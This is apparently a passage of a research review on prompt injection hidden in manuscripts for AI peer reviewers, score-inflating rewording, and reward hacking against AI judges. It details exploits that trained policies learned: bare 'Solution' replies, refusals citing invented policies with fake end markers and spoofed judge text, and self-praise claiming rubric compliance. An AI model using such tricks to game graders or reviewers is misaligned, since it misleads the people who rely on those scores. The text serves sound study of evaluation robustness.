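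Leniency also affects the largest medical study, *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, by Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026). They had four models accept or reject 180 manuscripts in cardiology and critical care, then hid an instruction in each one to do the opposite. The models reversed their verdict in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). DeepSeek-V3 reversed all of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.8%, GPT-4 82.8% and Claude Opus 4 57.2%.

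These figures are weak evidence of how much a dishonest author could gain. The models had accepted the manuscript in 643 of the 720 cases, so about nine in ten of the hidden instructions were to reject it. In the 77 cases where the model had rejected the manuscript, the instruction to accept it succeeded 58 times, or 75%. Even that rate may overstate the instruction's effect, because the study didn't have the models review the unaltered manuscripts a second time. DeepSeek-V3 had accepted 177 of its 180 manuscripts, and it might well have accepted the other three on a second review without the instruction. Chance can't explain the reversals from acceptance to rejection, since DeepSeek-V3 went on to reject all 177.

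In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (*JAMA Network Open*), Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) started from the opposite baseline, with no recommendations to accept. They used four versions of one urology paper, the original and three with planted flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed each version 30 times in every condition. Adding a hidden sentence that praised the article and recommended acceptance without revision raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance to nearly 100% for all three models.

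Without the hidden sentence, these models accepted nothing, while the models in the urology study accepted almost everything. The difference is probably due mainly to the choice of verdicts. Tomazini and colleagues sorted every recommendation into accept or reject, while the models in the urology study could also ask for revisions. Claude 3 Haiku gave the paper an average of 4 out of 5 without the hidden sentence but never recommended accepting it. For that model, the jump in acceptance from 0% to nearly 100% may be a step from "accept after small changes" to "accept". Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score rose much more, from 2.50 to 5.00.

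The hidden sentence also made the models less likely to identify all the planted flaws, which they did in 18.9% of reviews without it and 8.5% with it. Nearly all of this drop came from flaws in the methods section, where the rate fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. On the easier test of naming at least one flaw, the only significant fall was for the results section, from 74.4% to 62.2%. The 30 repetitions all used one underlying paper, so they show how consistently the models behave on that paper but not whether the numbers would hold for others.

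All of these experiments used papers from machine learning or medicine, where a reviewer can at least check for a missing baseline or a wrong statistical test.

### Can the reviewer's own prompt prevent it?

The person using the AI reviewer also writes an instruction, and that instruction can affect the rating more than the hidden one. When GPT-5-mini had sample papers for comparison, it rated 50% of the ICLR papers that Zhu and colleagues tested as an 8. When they told it to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, that share fell to 7%. Their published percentages imply that the average rating fell by roughly one point, almost three times as much as the generic hidden command had raised it.

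But asking a model to be strict doesn't make it ignore hidden text. Choi and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that encouraged criticism, and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still recommended acceptance every time the hidden sentence was present. GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance, but its scores still rose, and it recommended minor revisions for every manuscript, including the flawed ones.

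Tomazini and colleagues warned the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report any they found. The models still reversed 76.8% of their verdicts, compared with 84.4% without the warning, and the researchers concluded that the warning made no meaningful difference.

The warning seems to have helped against instructions to accept a paper, which are the ones that matter to an author seeking publication. Their success rate fell from 75% to 40%. The lower figure is 31 successes out of 77, which is a small sample, and Claude Opus 4 accounts for much of the drop, going from 15 successes out of 32 to 3. Instructions to reject a paper remained about as effective as before, succeeding 81% of the time instead of 86%.

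The models often noticed a hidden instruction and still followed it. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but reversed its verdict on 99.4% of them. Claude Opus 4 reported it in 98.8% and reversed 38.9%. A reviewer who read DeepSeek-V3's report would at least know to distrust the verdict, but an automated system that collected only the verdicts would lose that information.

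### Hidden instructions in real papers

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions in 17 arXiv preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries (Nair 2026, *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers*). The researcher Zhicheng Lin counted 18 such manuscripts the same month. Most reports quoted blunt commands to be positive, but Lin also found long outlines of which strengths the model should praise and which trivial weaknesses it should mention.

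One group of authors said they would withdraw their paper. Another author defended the practice as a way to expose reviewers who use AI against the rules, and Keuper notes that some commentators call it self-defence. The defence has some merit, because a hidden instruction doesn't affect a reviewer who reads the paper. But the instruction doesn't have to ask for praise. Collu and colleagues showed that an author can instead make the model refuse the task or leave a harmless mark in the review. Either would obstruct or expose a careless reviewer without earning a better score. Lin makes a similar objection.

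ICML ruled that hiding an instruction in a paper to obtain a favourable review is misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. This seems right, since offering a bribe is wrong even if the person offered it isn't allowed to take it. ICLR's 2026 policy also classes hidden instructions to language models as misconduct, and guidelines in South Korea now ban them, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

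The instructions have since turned up in journals. On 18 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *‘Write a positive review’* (2026) reported that published articles still contained text telling AI reviewers to assess them favourably. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, had drawn public attention to one in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) confirmed that by the next day the publisher had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies.

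*Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the authors admitted adding the text to a revised manuscript. The text remained there through the rest of the editorial process and appeared in print. This is good evidence that nobody involved checked the file for hidden words, but it doesn't establish that any reviewer used AI or that the instruction changed a verdict.

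Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, searched Google Scholar out of curiosity for phrases typical of hidden prompts and found a preprint with a tiny instruction concealed in a figure. The journal version of the paper doesn't contain it.

We can't tell from such finds how common the practice is. A search for a familiar phrase misses instructions that are worded differently, and Collu and colleagues disguised theirs against simple searches without making them ineffective. Authors can also delete the text before publication, so the cases in journals probably come from careless authors. Journals and conferences keep most submissions confidential, so nobody outside can count how many contained an instruction. Brown's preprint was on SSRN, a server where Lin had found nothing in 2025, but the two searches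 used different methods, so they can't show that the practice is spreading.

They can't tell us how often an instruction succeeds either. For that, a reviewer must give the file to a language model, the software must pass on the hidden text, the model must follow it, and the reviewer must keep the result. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. If a paper has three reviewers and each uses AI with that probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

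1 − (1 − 0.158)³ ≈ 0.40.

The chance that a hidden instruction reaches a model would be lower than the share of reviews that are AI-assisted, because some reviewers read the paper themselves and use a model only to polish their wording.

### Conferences that hide instructions for reviewers

In 2026 ICML also used hidden text, to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. Each reviewer had agreed to one of two policies, one of which forbade any use of language models. The organisers added hidden text to every submitted PDF, asking any model that read it to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both phrases by accident. In the organisers' tests, most models complied more than 80% of the time. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation across the whole conference at about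 1 in 10,000.

The organisers caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had promised not to, and rejected 497 papers. ICML's account also mentions 398 reviewers. The 506 seem to be all the reviewers caught, and the 398 those who were reviewing as a condition of having submissions of their own. ICML rejected the submissions tied to those 398, some of whom evidently had more than one. The remaining 108 would then have had no submission to reject.

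Critics objected that the organisers had altered authors' files without telling them, and that setting a trap damages the trust reviewing depends on. Supporters replied that asking reviewers for a promise had clearly not worked. The organisers' instruction differs in an important way from a dishonest author's, because it is meant to leave a harmless mark in the review without changing the verdict. The organisers also punish reviewers only for breaking a rule they had accepted.

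The 506 are probably only some of the reviewers who broke the rule. The trap misses anyone whose software drops hidden text, whose model doesn't follow the instruction, or who rewrites the review before submitting it. The admissions in Dudík's survey also suggest the real number was higher.

In ICML's operation, hundreds of real reviewers gave a manuscript to a model, the model followed a hidden instruction, and the reviewers submitted the result without noticing the odd phrases. The laboratory experiments can't provide this kind of evidence. An instruction to praise the paper could get into a review the same way, but it would be less likely to work, because models like GPT-5.4 already ignore most such requests, and a reviewer who overlooks a strange phrase may still object to a rating of 10 for a weak paper.

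## Can visible rewording raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the paper?

Visible rewording does raise AI reviewers' scores. In experiments from 2026, the average gain ranged from about half a point to one and a quarter points out of 10. The gain depended mainly on how much of the paper a program could rewrite and how many versions it could try. Showing that the papers got no better is harder, because a reworded paper might deserve some of its gain.

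### Searching for a better abstract

Li and colleagues altered only the abstracts of 100 papers. ICLR had rejected 40 of them, the Agents4Science conference had rejected another 40 that were AI-generated, and *Nature Communications* had published the other 20. The abstract made up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text.

A language model wrote each new abstract under one of three sets of instructions. For same-meaning versions, it had to reword the abstract without adding, removing, softening or strengthening anything, then check that the meaning hadn't changed. For fresh rewrites, it wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper. For "overclaiming" versions, it kept the content but made the contribution sound more important.

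The search ran for five rounds. In each round the model usually wrote four candidate abstracts, and the AI reviewer reviewed the paper six times with each one. If the best candidate scored higher than the current abstract, it became the starting point for the next round. The search took about five minutes and $1 per paper. The researchers then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the reworded one. They counted a success if the average rating rose and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level.

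The search succeeded on about 38% of the 80 rejected papers, using the best of the three strategies for each paper. Where it succeeded, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Luck can't explain that success rate, since three tests at the 5% level would produce a false success for at most 15% of papers. But these averages cover only the successes. If the other papers gained nothing, the averages over all 80 would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points.

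Li and colleagues also report that scores rose for more than 60% of papers, including rises that weren't significant. This is weak evidence that rewording works, because even if it had no effect, the best of three new versions could beat the original by luck in up to three cases out of four.

Abstracts tuned for one AI reviewer also raised scores from other AI reviewers, including larger models from the same company, models from a rival company, and the same model with shorter or longer reviewing instructions. Scores rose for fewer papers, but when they rose, the increase was about as large. An author can therefore raise a paper's score without knowing which model a reviewer will use.

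The evidence for journal papers is weaker. Fresh rewrites succeeded on four of the 20 *Nature Communications* papers with Gemini 3 Flash and on one with GPT-5.4 Mini. One success in 20 is what a test at the 5% significance level would produce by chance. These papers were about twice as long, so the abstract made up less of what the model read.

Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could move some editors from rejection to acceptance, but they report no experiment with editors. They show that a paper's eight ratings agreed more closely after both same-meaning and fresh rewrites, and they argue that an editor would find more consistent ratings harder to dismiss. That is plausible, but the effect of an inflated review would depend on what else the editor sees. A 1.31-point rise in the AI rating would count in full if an editor screened submissions by that rating alone, but it would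 raise the average by only about a third of a point if the editor averaged it with three human ratings.

### Rewriting the rest of the paper

An author can ask for a single rewrite instead of running a search. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, call this "paper laundering". They gave a model a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, and asked for a version that would score 10. They tested 60 papers from ICLR 2026 in 24 conditions, combining four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. A rewrite cost about $0.25, and the average score rose by 0.45 points.

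Part of that gain came from changes to content, not just wording. The prompts told the model to fix every weakness and add missing content, but it couldn't run experiments. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another a theorem without a proof. Such additions make a paper worse, so the AI's score *f* rose while the true quality *V* probably fell.

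In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a program to revise papers without changing their evidence. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the methods and analysis, but it couldn't change the data, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. In each of up to eight rounds, it read the latest AI reviews, chose from more than 20 editing strategies, and kept the new version only if the reviews improved. Across more than 500 preprints and three reviewing models, the average score rose by 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

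They also compared their method with simpler ones on a subset of the papers. The table shows the average rise in the scores given by two reviewing models.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper, as in Baumann and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated search, abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated rewriting with a fixed set of strategies | 0.90 | 0.55 |
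| Repeated rewriting with strategies chosen from the reviews | 1.53 | 1.02 |

Searching over rewordings of the abstract alone did at least as well as rewriting the whole paper once. Repeated feedback from the reviewer seems to matter more than how much text an author changes. This is a bad sign for training, because a policy gets feedback from its judge thousands of times.

However, when a paper's weakness was a concrete gap, such as experiments on a single dataset, its score levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, just short of acceptance. Attempts to explain criticism away were also risky. Yang and colleagues found that the praise in the reviews grew stronger in 86.1% of rounds, but the criticism grew harsher in 31.6%. AI reviewers evidently still penalize some real faults however an author describes them.

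### Which changes raise the score?

Baumann and colleagues counted the words that laundering added and removed. The average paper gained 52.4 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and lost 29.4. It gained 33.5 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and lost 23.0. They report these as changes of +78% and +45%, but the percentages compare words added with words removed, not each paper's totals before and after. The net gain was about 23 hedging words and ten words of emphasis in a whole paper.

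A more direct experiment found that AI reviewers reward confident wording, although these counts might suggest that they reward hedging. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, instructed Claude Opus 5 to write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers without changing the scientific content. All six AI reviewers they tested scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%. It would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

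The researchers then changed hedges and words of emphasis separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers in this test. Adding emphasis to the cautious versions didn't reliably raise their scores. So the laundered papers probably gained despite their extra hedges, or had too few to matter.

Most of the difference arose because the reviewers penalized heavy hedging. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, nine times as many as the originals, and all six reviewers scored them below the originals. Only two of the six scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, so an author who already writes plainly would gain little by sounding more confident.

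Polishing the English made even less difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared grammatical versions with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native and non-native writers, and found no significant difference in any reviewer's scores. Yang and colleagues' results agree. Their program kept 27.8% of the versions with local polishing, slightly below its overall rate of 30.8%. It kept 49.3% of those that repositioned the paper against earlier work and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion. The program chose its strategies to suit each paper, so these rates don't isolate each strategy's effect, but they suggest that AI reviewers respond more to how a paper describes its importance than to smooth prose.

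In one example, an AI review criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The program's revision described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the next review repeated that phrase as a strength. Yang and colleagues also found that the program added or strengthened a list of the paper's contributions in 87.2% of the first successful rounds. The surgeon paragraph's new opening, "We offer a novel argument", is the same kind of edit.

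### Does the reworded paper deserve its higher score?

Clear writing is part of a good paper, and reviewers are asked to judge it, so if rewording makes a paper clearer, a higher score may be correct. Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering adds no experiments and is meant to suit the AI reviewer's preferences. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an author can revise purely for the score and still improve the paper. Their evidence of invented results is a better answer, but it applies only to papers that contain such results.

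The same-meaning abstracts are a stronger test, because they gave the reviewer no new information. They still raised scores, in one case from 3 (reject) to 6 (just above the acceptance threshold). If the rewording had raised scores by making the abstracts clearer, the presentation score should have risen most, but Li and colleagues found that the soundness and contribution scores rose more.

Soundness is the most informative of these scores because it measures whether the methods are valid and the evidence supports the claims, and the methods and evidence were the same in both reviews. A clearer abstract might justify a somewhat higher contribution score by helping a reader see why the work matters, but it can't make an experiment more rigorous. The rise in soundness was therefore an error, unless the original abstract had caused the reviewer to misread the methods.

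The "overclaiming" abstracts also raised scores, but this doesn't establish that AI reviewers reward false claims. Exaggeration makes a paper worse, so any reward for it would be undeserved. But the model was instructed to keep every claim factually correct, retain necessary caution and avoid exaggeration, so some of these abstracts may have been accurate and explained the contribution better.

The objection is strongest against the fresh rewrites, the most successful of the three strategies. The instructions for them were to write clearly, coherently and precisely and to avoid hype, which is advice a human editor might give an author.

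The other experiments also mixed different kinds of edits. Yang and colleagues' program can scale back overstated claims, which improves a paper, but it can also delete admissions that the experiments are insufficient, which readers need to know. The confident and cautious versions don't always make the same claim, either. In one example from Macharla Vasu and colleagues, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it, so a reviewer who scores the second version lower may be correctly responding to a weaker claim.

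Li and colleagues try to hold *V* constant by changing only the abstract, but they didn't have human experts score both versions blind. The rise in soundness scores is good evidence that part of the gain is undeserved. Without the blind comparison, we don't know how large that part is.

### Papers with invented results

A high score can't be defended as a reward for clarity when a paper's results are made up. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write complete machine-learning papers without running any experiments. Three older OpenAI models reviewed them, and a paper counted as accepted if its average score reached a threshold. The stricter of two thresholds was meant to accept real ICLR submissions at about the conference's own rate of 32%. Papers claiming spectacular improvements passed it 67.0% of the time and the looser one 82.0% of the time.

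The reviewers often gave good scores to papers they had flagged. One reviewer, o3, raised integrity concerns about 38.4% of the papers with spectacular results but gave a third of those an acceptance-level score. In a follow-up test on 50 real and 50 invented papers, the researchers asked the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication. The share of papers with at least one flag rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%.

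Jiang and colleagues gave the writing model no information about the reviewing system and no feedback from it, so optimising the papers against the reviewers might well have raised acceptance further. But their experiment is weak evidence about wording, because the invented papers reported spectacular results that would deserve a high score if they were real. A human reviewer with only the PDF might believe those results too, and the study had no human reviewers score the papers for comparison. Its clearest finding is that flagging a paper as suspicious may have little effect on the score an AI reviewer gives it.

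### Shared and scattered errors

Human reviewing is also unreliable. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. They still prefer human reviewers because humans err in different directions, so averaging their scores removes part of the error. AI models learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. A rewrite that raises one AI reviewer's score may therefore raise the others' too, whereas human reviewers may not all fall for the same trick.

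A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose *m* reviewers each make errors with variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*m*.

Averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the error variance to 25% of a single reviewer's variance, σ², if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). If ρ is 0.5, averaging cuts the variance only to 62.5% of σ², and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 50%.

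In the sample of 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.14 respectively. Two AI reviewers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with each other more closely, at 0.49. Yang and colleagues report much higher correlations between AI and human scores, around 0.6, but they used a different sample and compared AI scores with the average of each paper's human scores, which removes much of the noise from individual reviewers.

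The 0.49 doesn't prove shared errors by itself, because two good reviewers would also agree with each other. A rough calculation can help here. GPT-5.1 correlated with human scores at 0.26 and Claude at 0.12. If the paper's quality were the only thing that human and AI scores had in common, the two AI reviewers should have correlated with each other at about

0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14 ≈ 0.22.

The observed correlation is more than twice that. The two models therefore seem to share some standard that human reviewers don't. That standard could reflect a bias or a real merit that humans overlook. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 60 papers.

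The argument also relies too much on averaging to correct human reviewers' errors. Human reviewers share some biases, which averaging doesn't remove. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali that human reviewers rate the same scientific content lower when its English sounds non-native. Most papers also have only a few reviewers, so even the errors they don't share only partly cancel out.

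AI reviewers don't share every weakness. Li and colleagues' tuned abstracts worked on fewer papers when a different model reviewed them, so a panel of different models should be somewhat harder to exploit than several copies of the same model.

If all authors laundered their papers and each gained half a point, the shared error would matter less because the ranking would stay the same. In practice the gains differ from paper to paper, and spending more money can increase them. On one paper that had resisted the ordinary search, Li and colleagues gained about one further point by spending 17 times as much. Universal laundering would also make papers more alike. When Baumann and colleagues compared abstracts and introductions across the papers in their sample, a single rewrite raised the average similarity in meaning from 0.497 to 0.529, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

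## Does a model trained against a judge find exploits by itself?

Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem of empty responses during a training run that used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The responses of the model being trained suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model had stopped answering the questions and wrote only openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting.

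The policy found this exploit without being told about it. Models often begin an answer with such a phrase, so the policy only had to leave out the rest of the answer. In later tests, the same judge accepted "Solution" for 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set. A policy that answers a smaller share of questions correctly can earn more reward by giving that one word than by trying to solve them.

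So a policy can find an exploit without help, at least when the judge is this easy to fool. In later experiments, policies also found exploits for better judges, including one exploit that took days of training to appear.

### Rewards that rise while quality falls

The general pattern predates judges that write their verdicts in words. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a developer can optimise a policy against an imperfect reward model before the responses get worse. Paying people to score responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

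The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as the models come apart. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

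where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log *d* = α/β − 1. Beyond that point, more training lowers the gold score even though the reward still goes up. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out.

This fall suggests that the reward model makes systematic errors on the kind of text that training moves towards, because random error would not normally make quality fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus noise unrelated to quality. Some high-scoring responses are then just lucky, so selecting for high scores raises quality less than it raises the score. If quality and noise have equal variance, quality rises half as much as the score. But it still rises, as Gao and colleagues prove for normally distributed quality and well-behaved noise.

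*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points to the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### A strong judge and its imitators

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, brought this design up to date in March 2026, with a strong model judge, gpt-oss-120b, in place of the gold reward model. The experiment had four stages:

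1. The strong judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, reasoning in writing before each score.
2. Smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to imitate it. Non-reasoning judges learned only the scores. Reasoning judges also learned from the strong judge's written reasoning, and then practised predicting its scores.
3. Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained on new instructions for up to 1,200 steps, with a small judge as the only source of reward.
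4. The strong judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 instructions that they had not trained on.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from those judges, while the strong judge's score for them dropped, as Gao and colleagues would have predicted. When the training judge was larger, the strong judge's score peaked higher and dropped later, but it still dropped with the largest one, which had 14 billion parameters.

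Reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against them earned nearly the maximum reward, and this time the strong judge's score rose too. It rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000 (three or four days into training, at about ten steps an hour), then much faster.

### Refusals that earned top marks

Liu and colleagues then read 100 responses from one of these policies, the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. All of them used the same strategy. Each response refuses the request, claiming that a platform policy forbids it, and then includes a line suggesting that the response is over. The text after that line reads like someone else's assessment. It approves of the refusal and states a policy that bans exactly what the user asked for.

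In one example, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change in order to succeed. The invented policy prohibited essays, personal development plans and any text of a set length. The strong judge gave the response a 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the ban as real, called the refusal correct and found no adversarial content.

The user got no essay, so the true quality *V* of this response is close to zero. The exploit works much like an instruction hidden in a paper, because the judge wrongly treats part of the text it is grading as information about how to grade it. Here, however, a human reader can see all of the text.

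Liu and colleagues think the rise was late and sudden because the policies discovered the strategy only after a lot of exploration. The strategy may instead have been spreading for a long time before it affected the average. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a pattern that raises its reward, and each training step multiplies the odds of that pattern by 1.01. After about 460 steps, the pattern would still appear in only 1% of responses, but after about 930 it would appear in half of them. Someone who read 20 responses on the second day would probably see nothing wrong.

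The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In this test, GPT-4.1 compared each model's responses with a baseline model's on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the 250 creative-writing prompts. Among publicly available models, only o3 scored higher (92.4%), while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and GPT-4.1 itself scored 78.6%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, where the baseline was a stronger model, the Llama policy scored 39.1%.

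A second Llama policy was trained against a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters, which compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, and the text it had learned was different from the first policy's. It inserted false end-of-text markers, praised itself repeatedly, and restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the other response for ignoring them.

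These results don't show that every policy learns such a transferable exploit. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

### Remedies that failed

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to make the judges more reliable. In one, the strong judge wrote a separate rubric for each instruction, and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used these rubrics both when learning to judge and when supplying the reward. In another, reasoning judges learned to predict the strong judge's scores without seeing its reasoning. The table shows how closely each small judge agreed with the strong one on an ordinary test set (100 means perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies.

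| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the strong judge | Strong judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, learned from scores only | 85.1 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, learned from the strong judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
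| Reasoning, 8B, learned from the strong judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the strong judge on ordinary responses barely predicted what training against it would do. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the policies trained against it still went wrong. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but training against them produced opposite results.

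Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the strong judge's reasoning to be effective. This is true if "effective" means producing policies that the strong judge scores highly. But the results could also arise if the small judges, by imitating the strong judge's reasoning, learned its errors along with its standards, so that the same responses got undeserved high scores from both. If so, the strong judge was not an independent check on the small ones.

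They also tried a common safeguard against reward hacking, a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further the policy moves from its starting point. None of the four penalty strengths prevented reward hacking when the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge supplied the reward. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty did little more than stop training early. In their experiments, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down.

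Finally, Liu and colleagues rewrote the strong judge's instructions, but it still failed to detect the trick. The original prompt already marked where the response began and ended, and instructed the judge to give very low scores to text designed to win high ones, because early experiments had shown that this was needed. They changed the prompt's format and structure, described the new pattern specifically, and put rules in the system message, the part of the input that a model should give priority.

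The rubrics and the penalty failed with non-reasoning judges, but nobody tried them in the runs that produced the refusals. The rewritten prompts failed on responses the policy had already learned to write, which is discouraging because the policy had no chance to adapt to the new wording.

### Less elaborate exploits

Most learned exploits are simpler than an invented policy. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions, each with its own rubric. They first trained one model to imitate a larger model that could see the rubrics, then trained it against a judge, Qwen3-32B. The model gradually learned to describe a good answer instead of giving one. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric, and the judge gave this response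 full marks.

By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of this policy's responses. The team then regraded the flagged responses with the same judge, telling it not to give credit for claims alone, and the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. So a better prompt can expose a simple exploit, although this test, too, gave the policy no chance to adapt to the new prompt. A second policy, which had started from a different kind of imitation, showed the pattern in only 1.7% of its responses. Both policies had the same judge and reward, so what a policy already tends to write seems to matter a lot to whether it develops the exploit.

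A search can find an exploit even if no model's parameters change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another model that checked contracts for legal problems. A judge compared the contract-checking model's explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewriting model found that the judge favoured certain technical terms, and it added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the contract-checking model got no better at finding problems. Most of Wahi's test sets for this kind of work had fewer than 20 cases, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

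In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), human readers confirmed that a model's writing got worse after training against a judge. The small model had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge could see what the person had really said, and rewarded the model for matching its meaning and covering its information. The reward rose steadily. Two annotators then compared the model's lines with the real ones without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's line 36.5% of the time before training, but never after training against the judge.

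The model had learned to write long replies full of reassurance and needless questions. Sometimes it repeated recent lines of the conversation word for word, or offered several possible replies in parentheses, presumably because one of them might match. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these habits and added a reward based on length, but that led to new exploits. When the model could reason before it wrote, its reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2, compared with 1.4 without reasoning, but it became much worse at predicting what people really said.

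Other exploits would be hard to notice even for someone reading the responses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking the responses against rubrics. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models from different companies recheck the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

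GPT-4o-mini gave credit to responses that met only half of a two-part criterion, left a required point unstated, or stayed on topic without making the required claim. Nothing in these responses resembled an invented policy or a boast. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, but the model being trained produced more of them. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, which suggests that the responses were getting worse in ways that mattered.

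When gpt-oss-120b checked the rubrics instead, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. The Llama policy's refusals fooled this same model. Checking one criterion at a time may be harder to exploit than giving an overall score, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Small policies and substitute judges

Nearly all of these policies were small by current standards. Liu and colleagues' policies had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the dialogue model had 3 billion. A more capable policy might exploit a judge sooner, because it can write more kinds of text. But training might also push it less toward exploits, because its honest answers already score well.

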